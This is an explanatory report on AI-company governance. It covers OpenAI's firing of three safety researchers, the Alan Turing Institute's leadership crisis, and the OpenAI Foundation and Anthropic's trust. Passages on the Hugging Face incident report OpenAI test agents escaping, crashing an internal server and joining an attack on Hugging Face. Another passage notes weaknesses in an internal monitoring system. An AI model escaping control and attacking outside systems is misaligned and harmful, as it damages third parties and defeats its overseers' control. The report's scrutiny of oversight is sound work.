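CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that on 9 October OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI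 also gave reporters an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that the company did not fire people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved or who received it, so outsiders have no details to check. Employers often withhold such details to protect secrets or avoid lawsuits, so OpenAI's silence is not a sign of guilt.

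#### The researchers' account

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they published on 8 October, deny that they were the source of the leak. They say that The Information's article had harmed their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. In the letter and in posts on X, each of them also described the reason OpenAI had given:

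- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** said that OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations, and implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denied sharing any. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.
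- **Wang** said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

The three also mention a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They say OpenAI never raised it with them, so they could not respond to it.

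#### Comparing the two accounts

The accounts agree on more than the public quarrel suggests. Balesni's part of the letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, which confirms that he shared materials with outsiders. Wang agrees she opened the email. The three argue that this was normal at the time, and the letter says that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". Much of the dispute is therefore about what OpenAI's rules allowed in the summer of 2026.

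OpenAI's explanations are not entirely consistent. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not link the firings to communication with METR, although Korbak says this was the only reason it gave him. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) differs slightly, reporting that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests this work was at least part of the complaint. A manager in a short exit meeting may have mentioned only one of several reasons, but a written list would have prevented the confusion.

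The disappearing messages do not settle the matter either. Someone leaking secrets would want to use them, but so would many security-minded people, and Sutskever used a similar method to send his memo about Altman to OpenAI's directors. Any messages that have disappeared can no longer be used as evidence for or against the researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) adds that OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but told the Journal that its use was not the only reason for the firings.

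#### Retaliation or a search for leaks?

Some evidence fits the researchers' claim that OpenAI punished them for putting safety first. All three pressed for something that could slow OpenAI down or embarrass it. METR and Redwood Research tested an internal monitoring system in a pilot that ended in August. METR reported weaknesses in it, and OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected systems in use. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives about poor security months before the agents escaped, and that the executives wanted quick testing so that models could be released on time. This is good evidence that OpenAI sometimes put its schedule ahead of its staff's warnings, but not that it fired people for giving them.

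There is also evidence that the dismissals were not retaliation. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that summer for slower development of the most advanced AI, and OpenAI did not fire them en masse. The company also had ordinary reasons to worry about its secrets. Weeks before the dismissals, police had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

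OpenAI's choice of these three people is weak evidence of whether it was retaliating against critics or searching for leaks. Researchers who want more outside scrutiny also tend to talk to outsiders, so either motive could easily have led to the same three names. Better evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees with no connection to safety who used Signal for work or kept access to someone else's inbox.

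OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules, and they say it fired them for putting safety before its corporate interests. Both claims are untested. There appears to have been no lawsuit, regulator's finding or independent review of the dismissals, and METR declined to comment on them. Both sides have reputations to protect. The three are willing to criticize OpenAI, but they have not said whether they own shares in it or signed anything when they left. Korbak worked at Anthropic earlier in his career.

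It would help a great deal to see the written rules on outside contacts in force that summer, the findings of OpenAI's investigation, and the messages in which Balesni says he checked with his managers. According to the letter, he also discussed his work with board members and senior executives, who could confirm or deny this.

Korbak and colleagues worry that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict what outside evaluators can see. This fear is easier to check, because Altman had promised on 12 September to give such evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. In late October OpenAI said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, but gave no date. If METR gets the promised access, the researchers' fear will have proved wrong, though OpenAI could still have fired them unfairly.

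## The Alan Turing Institute: a charity under pressure from staff and its main funder

OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed are arguing over documents that neither side has released. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had a more public crisis because it is a charity that depends on public money. Its funder published reviews of it, and ministers had to answer questions about it in Parliament.

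In 2025 a minister told the institute to concentrate on defence, staff complained to the charity regulator, and the chief executive resigned. The institute's leaders said they were carrying out a hard but necessary reform, while staff described bad management and a toxic culture. Others blamed political pressure, or a lack of focus that began with the institute's founding universities.

### An institute with too many priorities

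The institute opened in 2015 to work on data science and added AI in 2017. It is a company limited by guarantee, the form that DeepMind's founders wanted from Google. Its trustees have the formal power to set its strategy and choose its chief executive, but they rely on a core grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the state funding body UKRI. The grant pays for executives, rent, lawyers and IT, so without it the institute might still have research contracts but could hardly stay open. In *Science and Innovation* (2025), Parallel Parliament's transcript of a House of Lords debate, the science minister, Lord Vallance, puts the grant at £20 million a year from 2024 to 2029.

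An expert panel reviewed the institute in 2023 for the research council EPSRC. In the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the panel praised the research but found that decisions were slow because the founding agreement gave every board member a veto. The founding universities were over-represented on the board even though they no longer paid towards core costs. The panel supported the institute's new strategy, Turing 2.0, with its three "grand challenges" of defence, the environment and health. But it could not tell which existing work would stop, or how the institute had spent its core grant. It made further funding conditional on a new constitution, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan.

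Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) gave the harshest reading of these findings. A separate governance audit described "a good governance system" with room for improvement.

The panel finished before the staff revolt and the minister's intervention, so it was not trying to explain either. It was not fully independent of the funder, EPSRC, which supplied its secretariat and one adviser and had an official on the institute's board. But it criticized EPSRC too, for making long-term planning difficult by awarding the core grant one year at a time.

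The claim that the institute had lacked focus for years is *supported*, but the claim that university control caused the crisis is only *partly supported*. The vetoes help explain why the institute had not chosen its priorities by 2023. However, before the worst conflicts, Jean Innes, who became chief executive that year, wrote in the institute's response to the review that it had already rewritten its constitutional documents.

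### From the staff letters to the resignation

In 2024 about 180 employees signed a letter saying they had no confidence in the leadership or its commitment to diversity, after the institute appointed four men to senior roles, Personnel Today reports. At the end of the year, staff sent another letter of no confidence, with 93 signatures, complaining of a "catastrophic decline in trust", according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*.

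By May 2025 the institute was closing at least 21 projects, and three of its four science and innovation directors had resigned, along with the chief technology officer. When Lord Clement-Jones raised this in the Lords, Vallance replied that the institute was independent and was handling the changes internally.

Less than two months later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary and head of Vallance's department, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr. He called for more reform at the institute to "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). "Sovereign capabilities" are technologies that the UK controls itself. Kyle also wanted a leadership team that reflected this focus, according to Villegas's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*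 (2025), and he made further government investment depend on change.

In August, staff complained to the Charity Commission. Greenberg's *Alan Turing Institute Staff Complain of Toxic Culture and Failures* lists their main allegations as misuse of public funds, a toxic culture and a failure to deliver the institute's mission.

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* quotes her official explanation, that the institute's transformation was concluding and "now is the right time for new leadership". She stayed until later that year, which fits an orderly handover, but in her explanation she did not mention the staff revolt or Kyle's demand for new leaders. The Guardian's *Head of UK’s beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns* (2025) reports that government sources pointed journalists to Kyle's letter when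 she resigned.

Her explanation is therefore *partly supported*. She stayed in her job for months after the second staff letter but resigned within two months of Kyle's, so his letter is the likelier trigger. But the complaint to the Commission came between his letter and her resignation, and no trustee has described what the board said to her. Board minutes from July and August 2025 could show whether the trustees asked her to go.

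### What the minister's letter changed

The claim that the government's letter pushed the institute further towards defence is *supported* by both sides' own words. In August the institute publicly agreed to "step up" its defence work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*. That October it announced a programme to protect energy, transport and other utilities from cyberattacks. It had also commissioned former air commodore Blythe Crawford to advise the board on supporting the government's defence and intelligence aims, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025).

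The letter explains less about the cuts, because the institute's leaders had probably chosen most of them before Kyle wrote. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* credits the letter with a transformation that removed 78 projects, but the institute was already closing projects in May, and the BBC's July report on the letter put the number it was keeping at 22 out of 104. Staff had also declared no confidence in the leaders more than six months before the letter, so political pressure cannot have started the crisis.

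Some critics thought the new direction was convenient for the leadership. In Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), they call the turn to defence "cover for broader institutional failure", and employees ask for a complete change of leaders. The turn may have served as cover, since a minister's order gave managers a respectable reason to close projects, but nobody has produced a message showing that managers used it that way.

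Staff described the letter as a threat to withdraw £100 million, the value of the five-year core grant. Making further investment conditional is a little less drastic than withdrawing the grant, but trustees who needed the money to pay the rent could not safely ignore either. They had the formal power to refuse Kyle, who could not dismiss them. But Gurr agreed with him that the institute should focus on defence, so the trustees never tested how independent they were.

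Ministers relied on that independence selectively. In September 2025 Vallance declined to assess reports that universities were threatening to sue over cancelled partnerships, because the institute was a separate legal entity (Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025)). The day before, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, he had written that the government was working with the institute to deliver Kyle's "vision". These positions are compatible, because a funder can choose what to pay for without judging its grantees' disputes. But the institute's main funder was then shaping its strategy while leaving complaints about its managers to the institute.

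Kyle moved to another ministry that September, but his former department kept the policy. In November it welcomed Gurr's commitment to "doubling down" on defence, though it added that health and the environment remained in the strategy (Parallel Parliament).

### A complaint that went back to the institute

Before going to the regulator, staff raised concerns with the institute's main funder, EPSRC, in December 2024 about the institute's finances, its duty of care and its protection of whistleblowers. According to Vallance's account on Parallel Parliament, UKRI passed the anonymous complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team and did not investigate it. By his account, an independent review followed, and UKRI received the response to it.

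In October 2025 Gurr told the BBC that a third party had investigated every concern and that there was "no substance" to them. The BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'* notes that he did not name the investigator. If the institute hired the investigator, this was a commissioned review, and outsiders know even less about it than about WilmerHale's review of Altman's firing. The whistleblowers, who still worked at the institute and feared losing their jobs, were not persuaded and called its new direction "the same words under a new heading".

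The complainants' motives are also open to question. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) argues that the complaint came from people whose projects the institute had cut, and that the institute declined because it lacked impact. People facing redundancy have a reason to attack their managers, but they may also be the first to speak openly because they have less to lose. The earlier letter, with about 180 signatures, was about senior appointments, not cancelled projects.

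The best independent evidence on the allegation about money is the funding audit that accompanied the 2023 review. The auditors gave only "limited assurance", because staff filled in timesheets inconsistently and the institute could not show that the staff costs it charged to some UKRI projects matched the hours worked. Such poor record-keeping could hide misuse, but the auditors did not report any. Most of the period they audited was also before Innes arrived.

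The Charity Commission, as an outside regulator, was better placed than a hired investigator to examine all this. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reports that the Commission opened a regulatory compliance case, which is not a finding of wrongdoing. The case was still open in October 2025, and it is unclear whether it has since closed or what the Commission concluded. The Commission published a report on Effective Ventures after FTX, but that followed a formal inquiry, whereas a compliance case can end with private advice to the trustees.

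In July 2026 a parliamentary committee found the regulator in contempt of Parliament for trying to stop two critical reports on an unrelated matter from reaching MPs, according to Civil Society's *Whistleblowers urge minister to retract ‘premature’ backing of commission leaders* (2026).

In February 2026 MPs questioned Gurr as the government's choice to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, where he was already interim chair. He told them that he allows 56 hours a week for work, and that over the previous year he had given 40 to running the Natural History Museum and 15 to the competition regulator (Business and Trade Committee's *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority* (2026)). He had also chaired the Turing since July 2022 (Charity Commission's *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*), and still did for most of that year. His figures leave one hour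 a week for the Turing, unless he counted that work as free time. This raises the question of how closely the chair could supervise an institute in crisis, though it is not evidence of a toxic culture.

The two letters support the claim that many staff had lost confidence in their leaders. The allegations of a toxic culture and misuse of public funds are untested, as is Gurr's denial. Publishing the third party's report, with names removed, would help test all three.

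### The funder's reviews in 2026

UKRI published the results of another independent review in April 2026. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but calls strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026) makes the verdict sound broader than it was. The panel recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. UKRI announced no cut to the grant, but asked for a plan by September 2026 for independent assessors to examine.

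The poor result on strategic alignment is hard to use as evidence about the institute's leaders, because it partly reflects the government's new priorities. In 2023 the funder's panel endorsed three grand challenges and said a national institute should be independent of vested interests. By 2026 the funder wanted a single mission built around defence, so an institute that had faithfully carried out the earlier strategy would still have fallen short.

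The recommendations on governance count more clearly against the leadership. The panel asked the institute to make its decisions about priorities more transparent and to reinstate outside scientific advice. The 2023 panel had interviewed a member of the institute's science advisory group, so outside advice had apparently lapsed since then. Gurr was chair and Innes was chief executive for most of that time. The claim of poor leadership is *partly supported*. UKRI's reviewers found weaknesses in how the leaders ran the institute, but did not say that these caused the revolt.

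The leaders' explanation, that they were carrying out a painful but necessary reform, is also *partly supported*. The 2023 panel told them to focus, and they could not have done so without closing projects. Vallance acknowledged some progress in September 2025. But Innes presented the transformation as nearly complete, and seven months later the funder still wanted a clear purpose and stronger delivery.

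Her successor, George Williamson, has adopted the language of sovereignty, arguing in October 2026 that the UK needs its own AI because other countries could cut off access to theirs (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). Yet a job advert from the same month, in The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*, still lists the environment and sustainability as mission areas alongside defence and fundamental AI research. Health, which ministers had said would stay, is missing. The advert may use old wording, but it describes an institute with more than one mission.

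On 30 November a review found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). This supports the view that the institute could reform without the closure some critics had wanted. The review came more than a year after Innes resigned, so it is weak evidence of whether her own reforms would have satisfied the funder.

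## How far mission-driven structures can be relied on

The Alan Turing Institute's trustees had the formal power to refuse a minister's demands but never used it. OpenAI's directors used theirs in 2023, and most lost their seats within five days. People who have studied such cases disagree about the remedy. Some think that financial pressure and pressure from staff will overcome almost any mission-driven structure, while others think a structure works if its directors are prepared and well informed. A third group values these structures mainly because they create duties that courts and attorneys general can enforce, and a fourth would trust only outside regulation.

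OpenAI has since rebuilt its structure, and Anthropic has gone public with an unusual structure of its own, so we can also compare these views with two designs in use.

### The pull of money and staff

Within weeks of Altman's firing, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita drew the lesson that a company with a serious social purpose has to limit the power of both investors and executives, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). Even then, he thought, a creative structure would struggle to contain the profit motive. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this problem "amoral drift", a company's slide towards maximizing profit even when its owners also care about other things.

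Other legal scholars have explained how the drift can happen in a company whose investors have few or no votes. AI start-ups pay for researchers and computing power partly with a stake in their future profits. Staff and suppliers then become "superstakeholders", who gain enormously if the company grows and can hurt it badly by leaving. Taking votes away from investors doesn't remove this pressure, because staff and suppliers can still exert it through resignations and contracts, which is roughly how Altman got his job back.

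The theory explains OpenAI's 2023 board crisis well, but it assumes that people with a stake in the profits will push for profit. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees petitioned for slower AI development, and many of them presumably owned shares. So although staff can defeat a board, they do not always want what investors want.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that guardians of a mission who answer to no investor may do too much as well as too little. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed, and Unilever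 lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors' decision did not stop the sales.

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI in 2023 as the second such failure, because the firing nearly destroyed the company and several safety-minded researchers later left. They have only two cases, and they describe the firing as apparently motivated in part by safety, whereas the directors testified that it was about Altman's honesty. It is also hard to say whether OpenAI would be safer today if the directors had done nothing, since Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year and might have left anyway.

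### Prepared and informed directors

OpenAI's directors made avoidable mistakes in 2023, which gives some hope to people who think better directors would be enough. At the 2026 trial, Musk's side called David Schizer, a professor and former dean at Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit practice. His answer to a hypothetical question about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review rested on disputed facts, so it does not show that the directors were right about Altman. It is better evidence that nonprofit directors should not overlook a chief executive who misreports safety reviews.

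Directors can meet this standard only if they have a way to get the information they need. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. The committee would make certain directors responsible for asking about safety and give executives like Murati an obvious place to take a complaint. But its members would still be part-time, and without staff of their own they would depend on managers for most of what they knew. They also could not stop employees who preferred the chief executive from leaving.

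### Duties that someone can enforce

The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring, and it now monitors whether the company keeps its promises to them. Its work reflects the view that a nonprofit is useful because it has a mission that a public official can enforce. An attorney general can go to court to defend a charity's mission even when its staff, investors and directors are all content.

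OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence for this view. In December 2024 the company proposed an ordinary public benefit corporation alongside a separate nonprofit that would do philanthropy and have no explicit connection to AI safety. After the two attorneys general reviewed the plan, the nonprofit kept control of the company. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), nonprofit law specialist Ellen Aprill says the settlement offers stronger protections than the earlier proposals. If OpenAI had been an ordinary company from the start, the attorneys general would have had no charity to protect.

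An attorney general sees little of what happens inside the company, which weakens this approach. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", as Not For Private Gain reported in its November 2025 update. But she would first have to learn that something was wrong, and most of the people who could tell her work for OpenAI or own its shares. Private lawsuits are even less dependable. Musk spent years in court over OpenAI's mission and lost because he had sued too late.

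### Outside regulation

Toner and McCauley left OpenAI's board convinced that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. A TIME article on Anthropic's structure quotes their argument that self-regulation without outside oversight becomes "unenforceable" under "the pressure of immense profit incentives".

Competition strengthens the argument, because a board that halts its own model cannot stop a rival from releasing a similar one. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether American companies will rethink their guardrails as they compete with Chinese models that answer almost anything. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's public offering document, that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone and thinks the whole industry would have to slow down.

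Regulation can also lead companies to promise less. Under California's SB 53, OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks the safety framework it publishes to comply with the law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down" version of the company's existing Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while under the new one it "may" seek their input. Lawmakers who want firm commitments will probably have to write them into the law, rather than penalize companies for breaking their own rules.

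Even with good regulation, a board would still have plenty to do, since someone has to decide whether to release a model that is legal but worrying.

### OpenAI since October 2025

On 28 October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that she would not object to OpenAI's new structure (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. But its control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which lets it appoint every director of the company and would still do so if the foundation owned a much smaller share.

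The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the main conditions:

- **Mission:** The company must have the same mission as the foundation. It needs the foundation's consent to change that mission, to sell the business, or, with some exceptions, to issue other shares that carry a vote on directors.
- **Safety decisions:** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. This is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation.
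- **Power to halt a release:** The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- **Information:** The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same papers. The company must also provide the staff, research and technology that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge.
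- **Supervision:** Directors from the foundation are available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year and senior managers four times a year. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco.

As far as the public record shows, the committee's power to halt a release goes further than any power the old board had in writing. But Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in if it disagrees.

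The boards of the foundation and the company consist mostly of the same people. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Aprill said of the others that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a financial interest. If halting a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $20 billion that it could have given away. A sincere director might consider that a good reason to allow the release, although the mission-only rule is meant to keep shareholders' financial interests out of such decisions.

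The attorneys general of Delaware and California both required the OpenAI Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who would serve only on its board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, to its board and its safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment seems to satisfy Delaware's condition, as reported in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. California asked for a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, though it would be odd to reject Christiano on that ground.

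#### If directors tried to fire Altman again

Under the two-thirds rule that OpenAI reportedly adopted in 2025, six of nine non-employee directors would have to agree to fire Sam Altman, so four could block it. The foundation could replace those four on the company's board, which could then vote again. That would be slower and much easier to notice than the 2023 firing, and the directors who wanted him out would first need control of the foundation's board.

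California does not require advance notice when a chief executive is fired. The foundation must give the state's attorney general 21 days' notice only before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction in its Class N rights or a move out of the state. Delaware asked for advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover replacing several directors at once but probably not a new chief executive.

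Outside investors could not simply vote Altman back in, because they do not appoint the company's directors. It is slightly unclear whether only the foundation can remove directors. California's memorandum gives it the "sole" power to appoint them but only "the power" to remove them, while JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes Delaware's condition as exclusive authority over both.

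The foundation is in a strong legal position, but so was OpenAI's board in November 2023, when its firing of Sam Altman was reversed. Informal pressure could still reverse a firing. Employees could resign together, investors could withhold new money, and companies that supply computing power could offer less generous terms when contracts came up for renewal. California's memorandum prevents none of this. OpenAI also reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, so directors would have to worry about the share price.

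#### How OpenAI's safety committee has used its powers

Kolter testified at the 2026 trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data also caused delays on many other occasions, and that managers did not push back. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers send it, because Kolter was under oath and describing his own work. But the public does not know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted. Because managers accepted the delays, they were also an easier test of the committee than delays managers opposed would have been.

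The committee's role in the Hugging Face incident is less clear. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to one of their tests on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

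Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. It also found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, although the company must provide the staff the foundation reasonably needs. The campaign criticizes OpenAI, but this account draws heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. The committee was due to oversee the company's investigation afterwards, but it could have been far more useful in late June if someone had told it about the test.

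After their dismissal that autumn, Korbak and colleagues named this committee first among the bodies to which they addressed their letter.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic value but elects four of the company's seven directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, who may not have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with" the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

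Four of the seats were filled in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The founders helped choose the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

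Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its stock market listing, describes a second special share, Class F. This share belongs to a company owned by the seven founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Ordinary shareholders divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they own. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

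KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic also plans to divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms after the founders' time, which would make it harder for a hostile buyer to take over quickly.

Anthropic's trust chooses directors, but under the company's S-1 the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Frazier found no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee. Its two members are the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust chose as directors.

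The trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board also gives the founders more latitude in choosing directors. Because of that power, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

#### Who can overrule the trust

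In May 2026, Fried and Reiter approved of what they call a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They think this will discourage trustees from the kind of overreach they see at Ben & Jerry's. But trustees who are supposed to restrain investors could also lose their posts if they restrained them too much.

In early October, loops looked for this kill switch in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and did not find it. The certificate allowed stockholders to convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent, so loops concluded that the kill switch must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public at the time.

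The founders' new share may have changed who can end the trust. If it counts towards the required majority, other investors can never end the trust alone, because together they hold at most 49.9% of the votes. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees have their own stock, Class E, which votes only on limited matters. On this reading, the managers and staff whose work the trustees oversee are also the people best placed to remove them.

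#### If directors tried to fire Dario Amodei

The trust's four directors would be a majority of a full board, so they could probably dismiss Dario Amodei without any votes from the founders' side. But in early October one of their seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, including the two Amodeis. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie under the certificate then in force. It is not clear that he could have done so in a vote on his own job, but the trust could avoid the problem by keeping all four seats filled.

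As a listed company, Anthropic would have to report the dismissal within four business days. It has no charity for an attorney general to protect, so unlike OpenAI, it would have no supervising official expecting an explanation. The directors would be wise to speak to the trustees first, because the trustees can replace them.

Amodei's supporters would have better formal options than Altman's had. The founders could keep him on the board as one of their own directors. If Mowshowitz is right, they could also join with employees to overrule the trust, and new directors could then rehire him. Anthropic's staff might therefore be able to vote to get their chief executive back, rather than having to threaten to quit as OpenAI's staff did.

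Anthropic's largest partners have less formal power than their money might suggest. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, and Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic could lose that money if customers left during a leadership fight. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company could therefore survive a few bad months, but it could not pay for its plans without continued sales or new investment.

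#### What the trust did in 2026

The trust used its power to appoint board members in April 2026, when it put Narasimhan on the board. Bernanke joined the trustees in June and Stubbs in October, a month before the listing. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put more pressure on the structure.

The trust also contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, in which the company assesses its progress on five aims, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Readers have some reason for caution, because Anthropic chose the aims and assessed its own progress. Experts quoted by ABC News said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

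None of this tested whether the trust can prevail in a conflict. In July the law professor Stavros Gadinis wrote in teaching slides that it "has never been stress-tested" (Gadinis 2026). Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions on military use was costly, but Amodei supported it, so the trust's directors did not have to overrule him.
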